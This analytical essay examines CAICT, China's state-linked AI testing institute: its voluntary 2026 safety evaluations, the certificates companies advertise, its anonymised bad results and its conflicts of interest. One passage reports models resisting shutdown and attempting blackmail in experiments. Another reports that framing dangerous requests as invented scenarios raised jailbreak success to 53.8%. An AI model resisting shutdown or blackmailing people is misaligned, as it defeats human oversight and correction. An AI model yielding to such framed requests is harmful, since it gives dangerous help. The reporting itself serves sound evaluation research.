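CAICT announced a list of tests for its first round of AI safety and security assessments in 2026 and invited Chinese companies to register. It scheduled the testing for June and July and planned to issue certificates and publish results afterwards. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, described the plan in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. The tests fell into five categories, and Ding gave an example from each.

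| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal safety and security of AI | Models that write computer code |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | AI smartphones |
| AI used for safety and security | Safety and security automation tests for AI agents |
| AI infrastructure | "Autonomy rate" of AI coding |

Registration is the most important step for interpreting the results. Because registration is voluntary, even a round run honestly would tend to show the better products.

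Ding mentions no fee and no rules on withdrawal, retests or the publication of failures. CAICT's own notice for a different evaluation that summer also omits these terms. The notice invited companies to sign up by 30 June 2026 for CAICT's first assessment of AI platforms for marketing and customer service. It sets out the standard and the abilities CAICT would test, and gives a contact person and a registration code.

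Companies may learn the terms only after they register. Applicants most likely pay, because CAICT sells AI assessments as a commercial service, but CAICT could waive the fee for a first batch to attract entrants.

The missing rules on withdrawals and retests affect how much a buyer can learn from a certificate. If companies can withdraw after seeing a poor provisional score, the published scores will be better on average than the scores of all the products CAICT tested. Retests are less of a problem, since finding and fixing flaws is a good reason to test. But a buyer would still want to know how many attempts a product needed to pass.

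### What companies do with a certificate

Shumei (数美科技), a Beijing-based seller of content moderation and AI security software, announced two CAICT results for its "guardrail" product within two weeks in November 2026. The product screens what goes into and comes out of an AI system and blocks dangerous actions. In the first announcement, *数美科技通过中国信通院多模态大模型安全审核能力评测* (2026), Shumei reported an "excellent" certificate from the second batch of CAICT's "智守安全" (roughly, "smart safeguarding") series. The test covered six abilities, including checking images and audio, blocking attacks and handing difficult cases to human reviewers. Shumei wrote that its product had reached a "national-level standard" and suggested that companies choosing a guardrail consider it.

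The second announcement, *数美科技通过信通院智能体安全护栏能力评估，获评卓越级* (2026), reported that Shumei had received the top grade in CAICT's first assessment of guardrails for AI agents. Shumei called this "national-level" recognition and ended the announcement with an invitation to its own security conference in December. A private laboratory could run the same test, but Shumei could not describe its certificate that way, so CAICT's connection to the state is part of what makes its certificates useful to a seller.

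The agent guardrail test again raises the question of which impartiality rules apply. CAICT measured the product against a specification, AIIA/T 0351-2026, and awarded a grade. Shumei calls this an assessment (评估), but it looks a lot like certification, which has stricter rules.

Neither of Shumei's announcements gives the number of companies that entered or failed. The same numbers are missing for CAICT's first results for AI agents that search for software vulnerabilities, published in October 2026. The security company 360 passed a test with 12 requirements, and 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) called its system the first in the country to do so. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether several rivals failed or nobody else had entered.

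CAICT also helps to publicise the companies it tests. In July 2026, it co-hosted a forum on AI agents in Beijing, where the speech and AI company Unisound (云知声) received three honours. According to *中国信通院首批智能体评估成果发布，云知声三项成果入选* (2026), Unisound's agent product passed a safety assessment, its document-checking application was added to a register of evaluated agents, and the company became a founding member of an open-source community started by CAICT. Unisound presented all three as achievements, although joining a community does not show that a product is safe. If CAICT wants companies to attend its forums and take part in its communities, it has a reason to stay on good terms with those it tests.

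### The bad results mostly have no names

CAICT does publish unfavorable results. In July 2025, it released safety and security evaluations of 15 AI models that write code: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu's GLM series. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as a controllable risk.

Ding found these tests intriguing but noted that CAICT had anonymised most of the results it reported. His summary gives the developers and the totals but does not match grades to models. Even so, at least five of Alibaba's nine models in the test must have been medium or high risk, because only four models from all developers did better than medium. The totals do not allow a similar deduction for DeepSeek or Zhipu.

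Ding does not report whether the three companies volunteered for this test or who funded it. CAICT may not have needed their consent, since all three release many of their models for anyone to download. If the developers registered and paid, the results are good evidence that CAICT gives bad grades to paying clients. If CAICT chose the models and paid for the test itself, the results show only that it will criticise companies that might become clients. That still counts in its favour, but it doesn't show how CAICT treats a customer who is waiting for a certificate.

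CAICT's measurements of hallucination, meaning false or unfounded output, follow the same pattern. Its 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, put hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media, and called the problem fairly serious in all current large models. Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that all 15 models in one such test exceeded 10%, but that their rates varied widely. A buyer would most want to know which models had the highest and lowest rates.

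In another case, CAICT reported that a model's rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to manipulate it. CAICT identified the model only as a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025.

In at least one exception, CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 together and named the model when they reported the results. They found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. The finding may well be right, but Ant is an affiliate of Alibaba, whose models compete with DeepSeek's.

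CAICT also repeats unfavorable findings about named foreign models. Its governance report states that OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in seven of 100 tests and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84% of runs of one experiment. The outside researchers and developers behind these findings had already named the models. CAICT's own hallucination figures, a page earlier in the same discussion of risks, do not identify the models tested.

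Anonymity may make developers more willing to cooperate, because a poor score won't embarrass them, and detailed results for named models could help attackers choose a target. But other Chinese testers do name models. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of China Unicom, itself state-owned, reported significant safety problems in DeepSeek's models. In July 2026, the data company Dongbi and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics published a tiered ranking of 38 Chinese and foreign models, according to *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026), a report in China Science Daily.

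Dongbi's test used 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Direct requests for dangerous help succeeded 7.6% of the time, and the rate rose to 53.8% when testers set the request in an invented scenario and added examples. Twenty-one of the models refused fewer than half of the requests made this way. A Chinese tester can evidently publish results like these together with a ranking, so CAICT appears to keep its results anonymous by choice.

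### How well the case against CAICT holds up

The usual argument that fees and ministry control weaken CAICT's independence has four premises: clients prefer favourable results, CAICT depends on its clients, it writes the standards it tests against, and its ministry promotes the industry it regulates. The evidence supports all but CAICT's dependence on clients, which remains unproven. There is no known case of CAICT changing an AI score to please a client or the ministry.

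Shumei's announcements leave little doubt that clients want good results. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, covers Chinese organisations that do work similar to that of Western AI safety institutes. It concludes that commercial incentives are probably an important reason companies take part in CAICT's evaluations, since they can show their scores to customers.

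Financial dependence is much harder to establish, because CAICT's income from AI developers is unknown. But CAICT's voluntary rounds fail if no companies enter, whatever the fee, and makers of security products can get certified elsewhere. In November 2026, a testing centre at the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute certified a guardrail product from the security company Venustech, according to 中华网's *权威认可！启明星辰集团AI安全网关获大模型安全防护围栏产品（增强级）认证* (2026). A company that finds CAICT too strict may be able to get an equally official certificate there. Competition could also make both testers stricter, but only if buyers compare the tests and not just the names on the certificates.

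CAICT has more freedom when it studies models that anyone can download, because it can test them without the developer applying. The argument about its dependence on developers therefore applies better to certificates than to research such as its study of coding models.

The evidence on standards is stronger. The specification for agent guardrails comes from AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT helped set up. CAICT's CTTL Terminal Labs also drafted security requirements for AI devices, and CAICT discussed them with manufacturers, chip designers and internet companies at a meeting hosted by the video platform Kuaishou.

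Token services show how close the two roles can be. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and that cloud companies charge for. The weekly bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AIIA began preparing a working group on these services, led by CAICT, with 22 organisations including Huawei Cloud, Baidu's cloud business and the three big telecom operators. Huawei Cloud passed CAICT's assessment of token service quality the same month, according to ITBear科技资讯's *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估* (2026). The group was too new to have written that test, but if it writes standards, Huawei Cloud could help shape the next test.

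One would need to see successive drafts of a standard to know whether a company in its working group weakened it. CAICT seems to regard industry involvement mainly as something to increase. In its governance report, it complains that China has no system for building safety benchmarks in which leading companies take the lead and smaller ones participate widely. Under such a system, the leading companies would help design the tests for their own models. The report doesn't discuss how to keep them from favouring their own products.

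MIIT's interest in the industry's growth also affects how CAICT writes about safety. The report presents good governance as a way to get more of the benefits of innovation, and its preface thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for guidance, support and assistance. A ministry that promotes an industry can still want hard tests, because unsafe products may frighten customers away, but it has less reason to want Chinese developers publicly shamed. Anonymous results would suit such a ministry, since the industry learns about a problem without any company losing sales. That might explain CAICT's habit of leaving out names, though there is no direct evidence that MIIT asked for it.

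Publicity about successful companies does little to help customers discover that CAICT certified a product too leniently. This weakens the defense that CAICT, like any tester, depends on its reputation. Attacks on certified products might help customers more, as might rankings like Dongbi's if they covered the same products.

State backing also gives CAICT some protection from any one client. It sells tests in dozens of fields, and the central government pays for its largest investments, so even a company the size of Alibaba would struggle to threaten its survival. But state backing also makes CAICT more dependent on MIIT, and it protects CAICT less from a preference that all developers share, such as keeping failures private.

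The best evidence of CAICT's independence is that it has published unfavourable findings, including one that placed 11 of 15 coding models in its two worst risk groups. However, most of these findings reflect badly on the industry as a whole rather than on any particular product. They are good evidence that CAICT's researchers can report problems, but much weaker evidence that its certificates are hard to get.

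### An ethics centre that would review and advise

CAICT may soon combine judging and advising in another area, AI ethics. Its Technology Ethics Research Center was preparing a service centre that would carry out ethics reviews of AI and also advise companies, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026). Bi Chunli, the research centre's deputy head, said in a presentation that work on the service centre would speed up in the second half of 2026.

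The plan follows rules that CAICT's own ministry, MIIT, helped to write. MIIT and nine other departments issued these trial measures on AI ethics in April 2026, according to an earlier issue of the weekly bulletin. The August 2025 draft was about "management services" (管理服务), but the final title refers to "review and services" (审查与服务). The measures therefore combine review with services, as CAICT does.

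There are practical reasons for the centre to offer both advice and reviews. Few people have experience of reviewing AI systems for ethical problems, and a small company without specialists may need help preparing an adequate submission. The centre can advise one company and review another without conflict, but it has a conflict of interest when it reviews a system on which it has advised. State auditors criticised a similar overlap at the environment ministry's nuclear safety centre.

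CAICT could avoid the problem by refusing to review any system it has advised on. Using separate teams for advice and review would be a weaker safeguard, since both would answer to the same management. If companies have to obtain reviews under the measures and the centre charges for them, MIIT will also have helped create a paid market for its own institute, much as it does with network-access tests for phones.

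### Why outside researchers still recommend CAICT

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted CAICT's commercial motives but still named it one of the most promising Chinese counterparts to the American and British AI safety institutes. China had no such institute at the time, so *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identified government-linked bodies that did similar work in research and evaluation, standards, and international cooperation. CAICT was active in all three areas, and the survey recommended it specifically as a partner on evaluations.

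One reason was CAICT's experience with third-party AI evaluations, which it had carried out since 2018. It also runs Fangsheng, an evaluation platform that checks AI output for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". Some tests check a model's answers for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations". The survey took these tests as a possible sign of concern about humans losing control of AI, which also concerns the Western institutes. CAICT probably also has considerable influence over Chinese developers through its leadership of AIIA.

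The survey did not use independence from the state as a criterion. CAICT's place under MIIT may be useful to a foreign safety institute that wants to compare testing methods or get a warning to Chinese policymakers, but that does not make CAICT a neutral judge of a particular company's model. The survey cautioned that institutions linked to the party-state may understand public order and morality differently from institutes in democratic countries.

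The Western institutes also need developers to cooperate. The American one signed research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. But it does not sell them certificates to show to customers, so it has less to lose commercially from an unwelcome result.

Ding based his assessment on CAICT's output. Comparing three Chinese AI safety evaluations in 2025, he called CAICT's the "clear standout" for regular updates. He also criticized it for narrowing its scope, because its first-quarter update that year covered only hallucination, but withdrew the criticism after finding its tests of coding models. He attributed the regular updates partly to CAICT's work with AIIA, an alliance that brings in companies to take part.
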